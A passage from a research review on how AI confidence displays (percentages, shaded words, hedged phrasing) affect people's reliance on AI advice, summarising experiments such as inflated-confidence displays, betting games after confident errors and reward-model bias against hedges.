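However, in a well-known experiment reported in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found that people made better decisions when the display exaggerated the AI's confidence. They argue that the displayed number is meant to help someone decide. If people give advice too little weight, an accurate percentage can lead to a worse decision than an inflated one.

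*"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a study in which researchers first collected thousands of responses from people who dated paintings, identified cities, spotted sarcasm and estimated incomes. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker, which they did only about half the time. They often changed their answers when the AI's confidence was 80% to 90% but tended to ignore its advice at 60% to 70%.

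Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict these reactions and used it to search for the display that would lead to the best final answers. The search was limited to displays of this form:

confidence shown = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

Here *A* is the log-odds of the AI's original confidence in its chosen answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that it is right to the chance that it is wrong. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display is unchanged. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%. The recommended answer and the ranking of answers from most to least certain stay the same, so the transformation worsens the AI's calibration but leaves its discrimination unchanged.

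In the main test, 50 new participants per task saw either the original or the inflated confidence. According to Stanford HAI, inflation raised final accuracy by about 2 to 6 points, depending on the task. In a second test in Britain, the gains were 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the researchers combined the data from the two countries.

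The result makes sense given how much more accurate the AI was than the participants. For paintings, the AI was right 90% of the time and unaided participants 64%. If their errors were independent, in every 100 questions there would be about 33 where only the AI was right and 6 where only the person was, so almost anything that made people follow the AI more would improve their accuracy. For sarcasm, where the AI was right 78% of the time and participants 73%, the split would be about 21 to 16, which leaves much less to gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger improvements on the two tasks where the AI was more accurate.

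This also explains why the same kind of exaggeration did harm in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Their participants started near 65% accuracy and gained 12 points with the well-calibrated display, finishing around 77%, above the AI's own 70%. They were already combining their knowledge with the AI's well, so agreeing with it more often pulled their accuracy back towards its level. But in the painting task, people who saw the original confidence in the first round of data collection finished at 76% with advice that was 90% accurate. Exaggeration can help people like these, who would do better to follow the AI more often, but it hurts people who already know when to overrule it.

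Exaggerating the AI's confidence has drawbacks even when it raises average accuracy. It makes wrong advice look more certain along with right advice, so some users abandon right answers they would otherwise have kept. It also hides information that people need for other decisions. A patient who would seek a second opinion below 80% confidence might not seek one if the display turns 60% into 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users and write that the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They didn't test experts or tasks where people outperform the AI. Participants also got no feedback on individual answers, so they couldn't discover that the confidence was inflated.

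### After a run of confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) used a betting game built around feedback. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and a confidence percentage. They bet up to 10 cents on their judgement of whether the answer was right, and then learned whether it was. In trials with real questions, some participants had looked up the answers to win more money, so the study used questions about invented facts, which left the displayed confidence as the only useful clue.

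The control group saw an informative display throughout, with confidence ranging from 45% to 85% when the AI was right and from 20% to 55% when it was wrong. The other two groups' experience differed only on questions 11 to 15. On those questions, one group saw only wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, and the other saw only right answers with confidence of 40% or less.

The five confident errors affected participants well beyond those five questions. Participants bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group, and correctly judged whether the AI's answers were right 78% of the time, compared with 89%. After the errors, they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group. Five underconfident correct answers reduced bets less, but earnings still fell to 4.2 cents per question.

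Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. One had no statistically significant effect on participants' bets, but three lowered them. Among participants who saw five, judgement largely recovered. After question 40, they correctly judged whether the AI was right 90% of the time, close to the control group's 92%. Their bets did not recover, averaging 5.3 cents against the control group's 6.8.

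Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bet as a measure of trust in the AI. Strictly, it measures participants' confidence in their own judgement of the AI's answer, since they could also bet that the answer was wrong. "Lasting" here means over 45 questions in a session of about seven minutes. Still, the game reveals a harm that Vodrahalli and colleagues could not observe, because their participants never learned the right answers and so couldn't react to confident mistakes. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore see no contradiction between the two studies.

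### Learning to correct the display

Given enough feedback, people can learn to correct for displayed confidence that is consistently too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants watched a short animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as most common and its confidence score, and judged whether it was right. The colours were equally common, so participants could learn only from the confidence score and from feedback after each of 50 rounds. The AI was right half the time.

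| Display | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers, and by the end only 19%. To describe what they had learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a simple model:

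log-odds of believed accuracy = *b* + *w* × log-odds of displayed confidence

The term *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. After each round, the model adjusts both in proportion to the gap between the accuracy the person expected and the outcome. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60, so people treated a displayed 50% as about 65%. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9 for people using the overconfident AI, who treated a displayed 50% as about 13%, and risen to 2.5 for people using the underconfident AI, who treated it as about 92%.

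Participants had much more difficulty with the reversed display. In that group, 44% still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups. They had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that an answer was right, but had not learned to treat it as a sign that the answer was wrong.

These conditions were very favourable for learning. The AI's error was constant, feedback was immediate, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. In the city experiment, participants had feedback on only ten photos, and the scores were much less informative. In an early version of that paper, Li, Yang and Lee (2024) describe three sets of photos on which the AI was right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, with confidence that differed by ten points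 from one set to the next. If the scores did not help separate right answers from wrong ones within each set, their AUC was only about 0.61. Chatbot users are usually worse off than either group, because nobody tells them which answers are right and the chatbot may be overconfident on some subjects but not others.

### Why discrimination matters more than calibration

If confidence scores are consistently too high or too low, users can learn from experience to adjust for the error, and rescaling can correct it. Neither helps if right and wrong answers get the same range of percentages, or if the AI hedges correct statements and states incorrect ones without hedging.

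In a 2025 paper, Li and Steyvers tested the practical effect of discrimination, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper also gives the formula for how much an ideal user could gain from it. In the experiment, 110 people picked the most common of four colours in a three-second animation. They made a first choice, saw the AI's choice and confidence, and could then switch. They learned the right answer after each of 100 rounds.

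| AI accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the scores carried no information, participants finished at about the AI's accuracy. With the most informative scores and the same AI accuracy, they finished 12 points above it. The AI in the last row was no more accurate than the participants, yet they did better with it than with any of the more accurate AIs whose AUC was 0.89 or lower. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, but the order matches the theory, and the results are not far from the ideal, which the formula puts at about 82% and 78% for the two AIs with an AUC of 0.99.

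The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues fits this pattern, since their matching and contradictory labels differed in discrimination and produced by far the largest gap of the studies here. Changes in calibration raised or lowered accuracy by about 2 to 9 points, depending on whether users were following the AI too little or too much. These results suggest that a designer who can improve only one property would do better to improve discrimination. Calibration still matters when users get no feedback, because they then tend to assume the numbers are accurate.

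### A lie detector with random confidence

Most of these studies found that people follow an AI more when it expresses more confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. In the study, 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident were true. Each account came with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), where values further from zero meant more confidence. Participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was right 54% of the time for one group and 89% of the time for the other. Every participant saw verdicts at five levels of confidence, from "indecisive" to "very confident".

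Participants' answers were closer to the verdicts of the more accurate detector. But the more confident a verdict was, the further their answers were from it, and Loconte and colleagues interpret this as rejection of confident AI. Part of the effect is built into the scale. Someone who always answers with half the detector's score will answer −5 to a verdict of −10 and −22 to a verdict of −44. The distance grows from 5 to 22 although the person follows both verdicts to the same degree. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the detector's, so the data can't show who changed their mind.

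When the detector called an account a lie, participants' answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than its verdict. When it called an account true, their answers were only 5 points closer to "lie". The scale is symmetric around zero, so it cannot explain this difference. The absolute gap grew with the displayed confidence for accusations but not for verdicts of "true". Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. In the main analysis, this pattern also depended on the detector's accuracy, but that result disappeared when the researchers put back the 120 people they had excluded, mostly for failing attention checks.

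This reluctance made participants less accurate. With the better detector, which was 89% accurate, their answers separated true accounts from lies with an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. The researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random, so a "very confident" verdict was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one. Participants would have done best to ignore the confidence levels and accept all of that detector's verdicts, including the accusations.

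## Scores, labels and highlighted words

Most experiments with scripted confidence showed people a single percentage or label, but designers can also score each reasoning step or shade the doubtful words. Both the display and people's existing knowledge affect what they do, because even an accurate score is of little use to someone who makes mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

### Confidence scores in an income-guessing task

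In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed 72 participants records of people from the 1994 US census and asked whether each person in the records earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight facts, such as age, occupation and weekly hours, and the chance that someone with each attribute earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants judged 40 more. In each case, they gave their own answer, saw some information from an AI, and then chose between their answer and the AI's. They earned 5 cents for a right final answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one.

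Half of the participants saw a confidence score, given as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated. In a separate split, half saw the AI's prediction, and the rest had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI without knowing its answer.

Participants who weren't shown the confidence score chose the AI's answer about equally often whatever the AI's confidence. Those who were shown it chose the AI's answer more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to choose it slightly less often when confidence was below 60%. The pattern held even when they couldn't see the AI's prediction. Zhang and colleagues call this better "trust calibration", and by trust they mean how often people went with the AI. Rehman used the same term for people's own belief that their trust was well placed, so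 two studies that both report better trust calibration may have measured different things.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between people who saw the AI's confidence score and people who didn't. The AI was right 75% of the time and participants working alone 65%. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so someone who knew only the score would have done best to follow the AI every time. The researchers had drawn equal numbers of cases from each ten-point confidence band between 50% and 100%, so a well-calibrated AI would be right about 55% of the time in the lowest band and 95% in the highest. In the highest band, people mostly agreed with the AI already, so the score could prevent few mistakes. In the lowest band, the AI was often wrong, but people did no better, so they gained nothing by rejecting its answer.

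Zhang and colleagues also tried to give half of the participants an advantage by having them work with a version of the AI that they knew lacked the most useful fact, marital status. But in tests this version was right 83% of the time, against 84% for the full one, so knowing the missing fact gave people little to add. Each of the eight groups also had only nine people, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. In a follow-up, nine more people saw a chart instead of a score, showing how each fact had raised or lowered the prediction. They followed the AI equally often at all levels of its confidence.

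### One score, scores per step and shaded words

Users with medical questions usually know less than participants in the income task, but they can look things up, as participants could in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. The experiment had four groups of 48 people. One group saw no cue, and the others saw either an overall score (the bar), step scores (the diagram with a figure for each argument) or shaded words. All the groups answered the same eight yes-or-no questions, and the AI got four of them wrong.

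One question asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. It has not, but the AI answered yes in two confidently worded paragraphs, with an overall uncertainty score of 55%. An attentive reader could have spotted the error from the list of sources below the response, because one title referred to "off-label use" of the drug in acne, meaning use the regulator has not approved.

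| | No cue | Overall score | Step scores | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Final accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

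An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group with no cue. The rates for right and wrong answers come from the paper's text. Its table gives slightly different rates of 82.0% and 47.2% without a cue, and 88.1% and 58.3% with shaded words. The text's figures are probably more accurate, because they average out to the overall agreement rates and the table's figure for the group with no cue does not.

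The researchers compared each of three displays with showing no cue, on about ten outcomes. Only the shaded words changed how often people agreed with the AI, raising agreement by 5.6 percentage points. This result only just reached statistical significance, and with so many comparisons, one or two differences of this strength could have arisen by chance.

Signal detection formulas can show whether shading made people more discerning or just more willing to accept answers. Villavicencio and colleagues did not apply them. The values below were calculated for this report from each group's average rates, so they have no margins of error.

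| Rates used | Measure | No cue | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the text | Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| From the text | Criterion (*c*) | −0.49 | −0.69 |
| From the table | Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| From the table | Criterion (*c*) | −0.42 | −0.69 |

With either set of rates, *c* is lower with shading, so people accepted answers more readily. Sensitivity rises slightly with one set and falls slightly with the other, so the experiment gives no consistent sign that shading helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

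The study also did not show that shading specifically increases overreliance. People who saw shaded words accepted 5.9 percentage points more of the AI's right answers and 5.6 points more of its wrong ones than people who saw no cue. The test of whether a display's effect depended on the AI's correctness was not significant, but the methods section appears to limit that test to the groups that saw a cue, so it may not have compared shading with no cue. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same behaviour would raise final accuracy from about 76% without a cue to 79% with shading.

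Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when only a few words in a response are shaded red, readers may take the absence of red elsewhere as a sign that the rest is safe. Some participants used the shading to find passages worth checking, while others called it "visual noise".

The overall score is the simplest of the three displays, and the group that saw it had the lowest accuracy, though not significantly. Villavicencio and colleagues propose that the model's estimates may have been overconfident. Yet the uncertainties shown to participants separated right answers from wrong ones quite well. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, and three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Across the 12 possible pairs of a wrong answer with one of these right ones, the wrong answer had the higher uncertainty in 11. A person with no medical knowledge who rejected every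 answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have judged five of these seven correctly. Participants who saw the score still accepted 55% of the wrong answers and rejected 23% of the right ones.

Seven answers are too few to say much about the quality of the scores in general, but poor scores alone don't seem to explain the result. The display may have confused participants. It showed uncertainty, so 87% was a strong warning, but a hurried reader could easily have taken it for 87% confidence. Some participants also wrote that they didn't understand where the figures came from, or that the figures didn't always match the quality of the answers.

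### Lower confidence and less checking

Overall scores and step scores made people less confident in their own final answers. This could be an improvement, since people without a cue rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but were right only about two thirds of the time. To help people judge accuracy, however, the drop would have to be larger when the AI was wrong, and it was not. With the overall score, confidence fell by about 0.2 points whether the AI was right or wrong. With step scores, it fell by 0.43 points when the AI was right and by 0.27 when it was wrong.

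The same problem is clearer in people's confidence in the AI's answers. Without a cue, participants rated their confidence at an average of 4.20 when the AI was right and 2.80 when it was wrong, a gap of 1.40. The gap was 0.96 with shaded words, 0.82 with an overall score and 0.57 with step scores. These figures give designers no reason to think that the cues helped people judge the AI, though they don't establish that the cues made people worse at it, because the paper again reports no significant interaction between display and correctness.

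Step scores also reduced checking. Participants who saw them clicked a link in the response on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without a cue, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were more likely to say they had based their answer on the AI (74.3% against 67.5%). Twelve of them did no checking, compared with five people who saw an overall score and four who saw shaded words. Neither the overall score nor the shaded words significantly changed the rate of clicks or searches.

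Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated reading the diagram as a way of checking the answer. Participants who had read its arguments and figures may have felt that they had already done the checking. But the answer, the arguments and the figures all came from the same model, so an error in one could easily recur in the others.

Checking less did not measurably lower accuracy, perhaps partly because some of the checking was unnecessary. In the paper's table, people with step scores searched on 15% of the questions the AI answered correctly, compared with 27% without a cue, but on questions it answered wrongly the rates were nearly equal (32% and 33%). Link clicks, however, fell by about half or more whether the AI was right or wrong. Checking also didn't guarantee a right answer. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence in the results answered only half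 of the questions correctly.

### Highlighting compared with a plain warning

Shaded words had a different effect in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 participants answered two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars. They first answered each question without help, then read advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad versions of the advice and assigned them at random.

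One group saw the original advice, which gave a direct recommendation and a short explanation. A second group saw the same reminder to verify the information added to every piece of advice. A third group saw uncertain words in red and slightly uncertain ones in pink. These highlights were based on token probabilities, rather than on something else such as whether a sentence matched its source. Red meant a log probability below −1 (a probability below about 37%), and pink meant one below −0.5 (about 61%). The fourth group got an "implicit answer", an argument that never named its conclusion, so participants had to work out which option it supported.

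The table shows the admission test results only for cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice. The last two rows were again calculated for this report.

| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice followed | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Bad advice followed | 56% | 44% | 38%* | 37%* |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
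| Criterion (*c*) | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance. Participants also followed less of the good advice, though that drop was not significant by itself. The criterion, *c*, moved much more than *d′*, so the highlights mostly made people more reluctant to follow the AI. In the medical experiment, shading moved the criterion in the other direction.

Nobody has tested why the two experiments had different results, but differences in their designs may explain it. Bo and colleagues had participants commit to an answer first, so anyone who doubted the AI could return to their own answer. Few participants in the medical experiment had an answer of their own. Bo and colleagues also used two fixed colours and reminded participants on every page what these meant, whereas participants in the medical experiment could raise the threshold for shading until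 most of the red disappeared.

Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio was highest with the disclaimer, at 1.62 compared with 1.17 for plain advice, and this was the only significant improvement. However, the ratio can rise simply because people follow less advice. If the group with plain advice had kept its *d′* of 0.26 but become as reluctant as the group with highlighting, it would have followed about 50% of good advice and 40% of bad advice, and its ratio would have risen to 1.26 without any better judgement. The gain with the disclaimer seems more likely to reflect better judgement, because people followed more good advice as well as less bad advice.

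The evidence for the disclaimer is still weak. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio when participants estimated beans. A warning that is identical on every answer also doesn't show users which answers to doubt. It could help only by making them read more critically, but participants spent about as long on the advice with the disclaimer as without it. Bo and colleagues add that people may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

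With the beans, people could follow the advice part of the way. Highlighting hardly affected whether they moved towards good advice at all (93% of cases, against 91% with plain advice), but the share who adopted almost all of it fell from 47% to 30%. With the implicit answer, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. The share who moved towards good advice at all fell to 67%, apparently because many didn't bother to do that step.

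Participants' opinions of the AI did not match how well they used it. Those who saw highlights rated the advice less accurate and less helpful than those who saw plain advice did, said it gave them less confidence, and spent longer on it. Yet on the admission test, their confidence in their answers rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the AI than after they had made the right choice. None of the three changes to the advice made a significant difference to final accuracy, which was 46% across all groups, up from 36% before the advice. If participants had used the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it, they would have reached 62%.

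### What people take a percentage to mean

A confidence cue can also fail because users and designers understand it differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups in which a chatbot answered a medical question and showed its confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label because it seemed more exact. They did not agree on what the percentage meant. Suppose that the figure is 85%. The interviews produced at least four readings:

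- The answer has an 85% chance of being right.
- 85% of the answer is accurate.
- 85% of the answer comes from the source it cites, or is faithful to it.
- The AI has already checked the answer, so there is no need to check it again.

Several people switched between these readings during a single interview. The readings call for different behaviour. Someone who believes the first should expect about one answer in seven to be wrong and may want to check important answers. Someone who believes the second might look for the faulty part of an answer that is entirely correct. Someone who believes the last has no reason to check anything. Model calibration fits only the first reading, so even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead people who hold another. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but it does show that a percentage needs an explanation.

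Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge how accurate a chatbot's responses were, and 45% were quite or extremely confident. This report calls that confidence perceived calibration. About four in five recalled getting a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. Nearly all said they verified responses at least some of the time, usually by looking things up online or reading the sources the AI had provided. Asking the AI for its confidence was among the least common methods.

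In the third part of the research, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no cue. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or doubtful wording. Participants studied the screenshot for at least 30 seconds and rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

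High-confidence cues raised the average rating to 3.77, compared with 3.62 for low-confidence cues. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The effect of displayed confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If the two effects add up, people rated a wrong answer with a high-confidence cue about the same as a right answer with a low-confidence cue, at roughly 3.7.

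Participants could not know that the researchers had assigned the cues regardless of correctness, so it was reasonable for them to give more credit to answers marked "high". Fregosi and colleagues found the same pattern in behaviour with logic puzzles. It is more surprising that the difference was only 0.15 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, although the percentages on the screen ranged from 30% (a probable error) to 85% (a probable right answer). Even answers with low-confidence cues scored well above the middle of the scale.

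After correction for multiple comparisons, people's ratings of how accurate the answer was did not differ significantly between types of cue, or between any type of cue and no cue. People trusted confidence labels slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had said they preferred percentages. Warren and colleagues write that confidence cues appeared less effective for medical questions, but the effect of confidence level on accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between topics. People did rate the medical answers as less accurate overall.

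The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of cue no longer affected trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large effect. On the five-point scale, trust rose by about 0.5 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.4 when it was wrong. The fall was somewhat larger if the cue had been confident. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes another experiment in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected trust more than the confidence of each prediction did. Chatbot users who don't get such feedback may never form more than a first impression.

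All of these results are about how participants perceived a screenshot. Participants had no decision to make and nothing at stake, and they couldn't open a source or ask a follow-up question. A difference of 0.15 points in rated accuracy doesn't measure how many people would have taken the wrong dose. Warren and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to a cue when they have to act on it.

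### An experiment in which confidence levels helped

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, report better results from a task in which people did have to decide. They showed 108 people 20 pairs of meals and asked which meal in each pair was better for keeping blood sugar stable in someone with type 2 diabetes. Participants chose three times for each pair, first alone, then after seeing the AI's choice, and finally after seeing one of six displays. Eighteen people saw each display. One showed the AI's confidence as a percentage stated by the model. The others were a written explanation, labels on the foods, a request to enter confidence ratings, questions to think about, and a chart of how often the participant and the AI had been right so far.

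Accuracy improved significantly in the group that saw confidence levels (p = 0.004). Chen and colleagues also report that these participants became more likely than in the previous step to follow the AI when it was right, and less likely to follow it when it was wrong. Neither the overall score in the medical experiment nor the highlighting on the admission test improved appropriate reliance. The paper gives no rates for this improvement, so its size is unknown.

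Across all six groups, the AI was right on 77.5% of the choices, and participants working alone were right on 65%. When participants first saw the AI's choice, without any display, they were slightly more willing to follow bad advice than good advice. They abandoned 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and corrected 42% of their wrong answers when it was right.

Working alone, participants were right in 42% of the cases where the AI was wrong, so always picking the better of the two answers would have given 87% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that confidence scores might improve decisions when people and the AI make different mistakes, as happened here. Chen and colleagues do not report whether participants were more accurate than the AI when its confidence was low, which would be needed to confirm this explanation.

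The display showed two percentages, the AI's confidence and an estimate of the participant's own chance of choosing correctly, and any gain may have come partly from the second. A language model produced this estimate from the participant's past choices and the nutritional values of the two new meals, and the model's instructions included the correct answer. The estimate could therefore have given participants hints that no real system could provide, about how hard a pair was or when to doubt themselves.

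Participants who saw the display also had one more chance to think, which could explain their improvement, and no group took a third look without a display. Some of the other groups had the same extra chance and did not improve significantly, which counts against this explanation. But with 18 people in each group, one display can easily reach significance while another misses it, even if the two work equally well. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the other displays significantly improved accuracy. It names the food labels in the results section but the written explanations in the discussion.

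After the task, people who had seen confidence levels, given as percentages, rated the AI's accuracy at 5.7 out of 7. Before the task, they had rated the accuracy of AI tools they had used in the past at 5.0, so the difference doesn't show that the confidence levels changed anyone's opinion of this AI. One participant wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

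## Hedged wording

Words express doubt less precisely than numbers, but people often find them more intuitive, as Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But*, note from earlier research. Here are four kinds of wording, using the question about listeriosis again:

- **First-person hedge:** "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that symptoms start within two weeks."
- **Impersonal hedge:** "It's not clear, but it seems that symptoms start within two weeks."
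- **Graded certainty phrase:** "I'm somewhat sure that symptoms start within two weeks", where the system could also have picked "I'm sure" or "I'm not sure".
- **Fixed disclaimer:** "This system can make mistakes. Check important information."

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a five-step scale of graded phrases, from high confidence down to declining to answer. Hedges and graded phrases can change from one answer to the next, so they can show users which answers to doubt, unlike a fixed disclaimer. The major chatbot platforms all display a disclaimer, but Villavicencio and colleagues point out that users still often accept wrong answers uncritically. Bo and colleagues tested a reminder, but the evidence for it was weak.

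### Plain answers sound confident

In a trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw only the opening words of each reply. They relied on confident openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time and on hedged ones about 10% of the time. They also relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, so a chatbot that never mentions its confidence sounds about as sure as one that claims to be certain.

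Zhou and colleagues also ran a 50-round version with feedback, using a new group of 25 people for each pattern of wording. When the AI was confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, participants soon followed the wording almost perfectly and made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the AI gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. These participants made the right choice 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the other 30, even though the wording was accurate again. Participants whose AI had hedged five right answers did worse at first (66%) but then recovered fully (98%). Dhuliawala and colleagues found that confident errors did similar lasting damage when the AI showed its confidence as a percentage.

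Models seldom hedge, partly because of how they are trained. Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, based on people's past choices between pairs of texts. Zhou and colleagues gave one reward model questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so the low scores for hedges can't reflect worse answers. In the human choices used to train reward models, people picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. This bias was small, but training can amplify it.

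### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The main evidence that wording can improve people's judgement of an AI comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). The study compared model confidence with human confidence in the same answers. Model confidence came from token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, it was the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other options. For short trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability of "true". To measure human confidence, they had participants read the AI's explanation, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimate the chance that the answer was right.

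The study's two main measures show how much worse people's estimates were than the model's:

calibration gap = calibration error of human confidence − calibration error of model confidence

discrimination gap = AUC of model confidence − AUC of human confidence

A large discrimination gap means that the model's probabilities help identify which answers are wrong, but its text doesn't convey this information to the reader.

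In Steyvers and colleagues' first experiment, 122 people each read the models' ordinary explanations for 40 answers. In the second, 179 others read explanations that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then calculated how well people judged the answers when the phrase matched the model's confidence.

| Model and questions | Measure | Model confidence | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
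|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | Calibration error | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 15.0 points |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | Calibration error | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 22.5 points |
| | AUC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| gpt-4o-mini, short answers | Calibration error | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 11.1 points |
| | AUC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording matched to the model's confidence reduced the calibration gap between people and the model from 16 points to 5 for GPT-3.5 and from 14 to 7 for PaLM 2, a Google model. For gpt-4o-mini the gap was only 2 points with ordinary explanations, and with matched wording people were slightly better calibrated than the model. The discrimination gap fell from 0.16 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, from 0.14 to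 0.09 for PaLM 2 and from 0.19 to 0.09 for gpt-4o-mini.

However, no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched the model's confidence. The phrases were unrelated to that confidence, and different people saw different phrases for the same question. Afterwards, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, that meant "not sure" up to a confidence of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the results look better than they should. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, people's AUC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65 and their calibration error 20 points, both better than with ordinary explanations.

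The low-confidence explanations also often contained weaker arguments, because the researchers had asked the model to explain why it was not sure. One short explanation began by doubting the right answer, A, and ended by giving D as the correct answer. Some of the drop in people's confidence may therefore come from the poor arguments rather than the words "I am not sure". In a third experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less sure, and the improvements were similar.

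Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the confidence phrase and the answer, in about nine words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were right (their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase and the answer). The length of a long, fluent explanation may therefore reassure people and weaken the effect of a hedge at its start.

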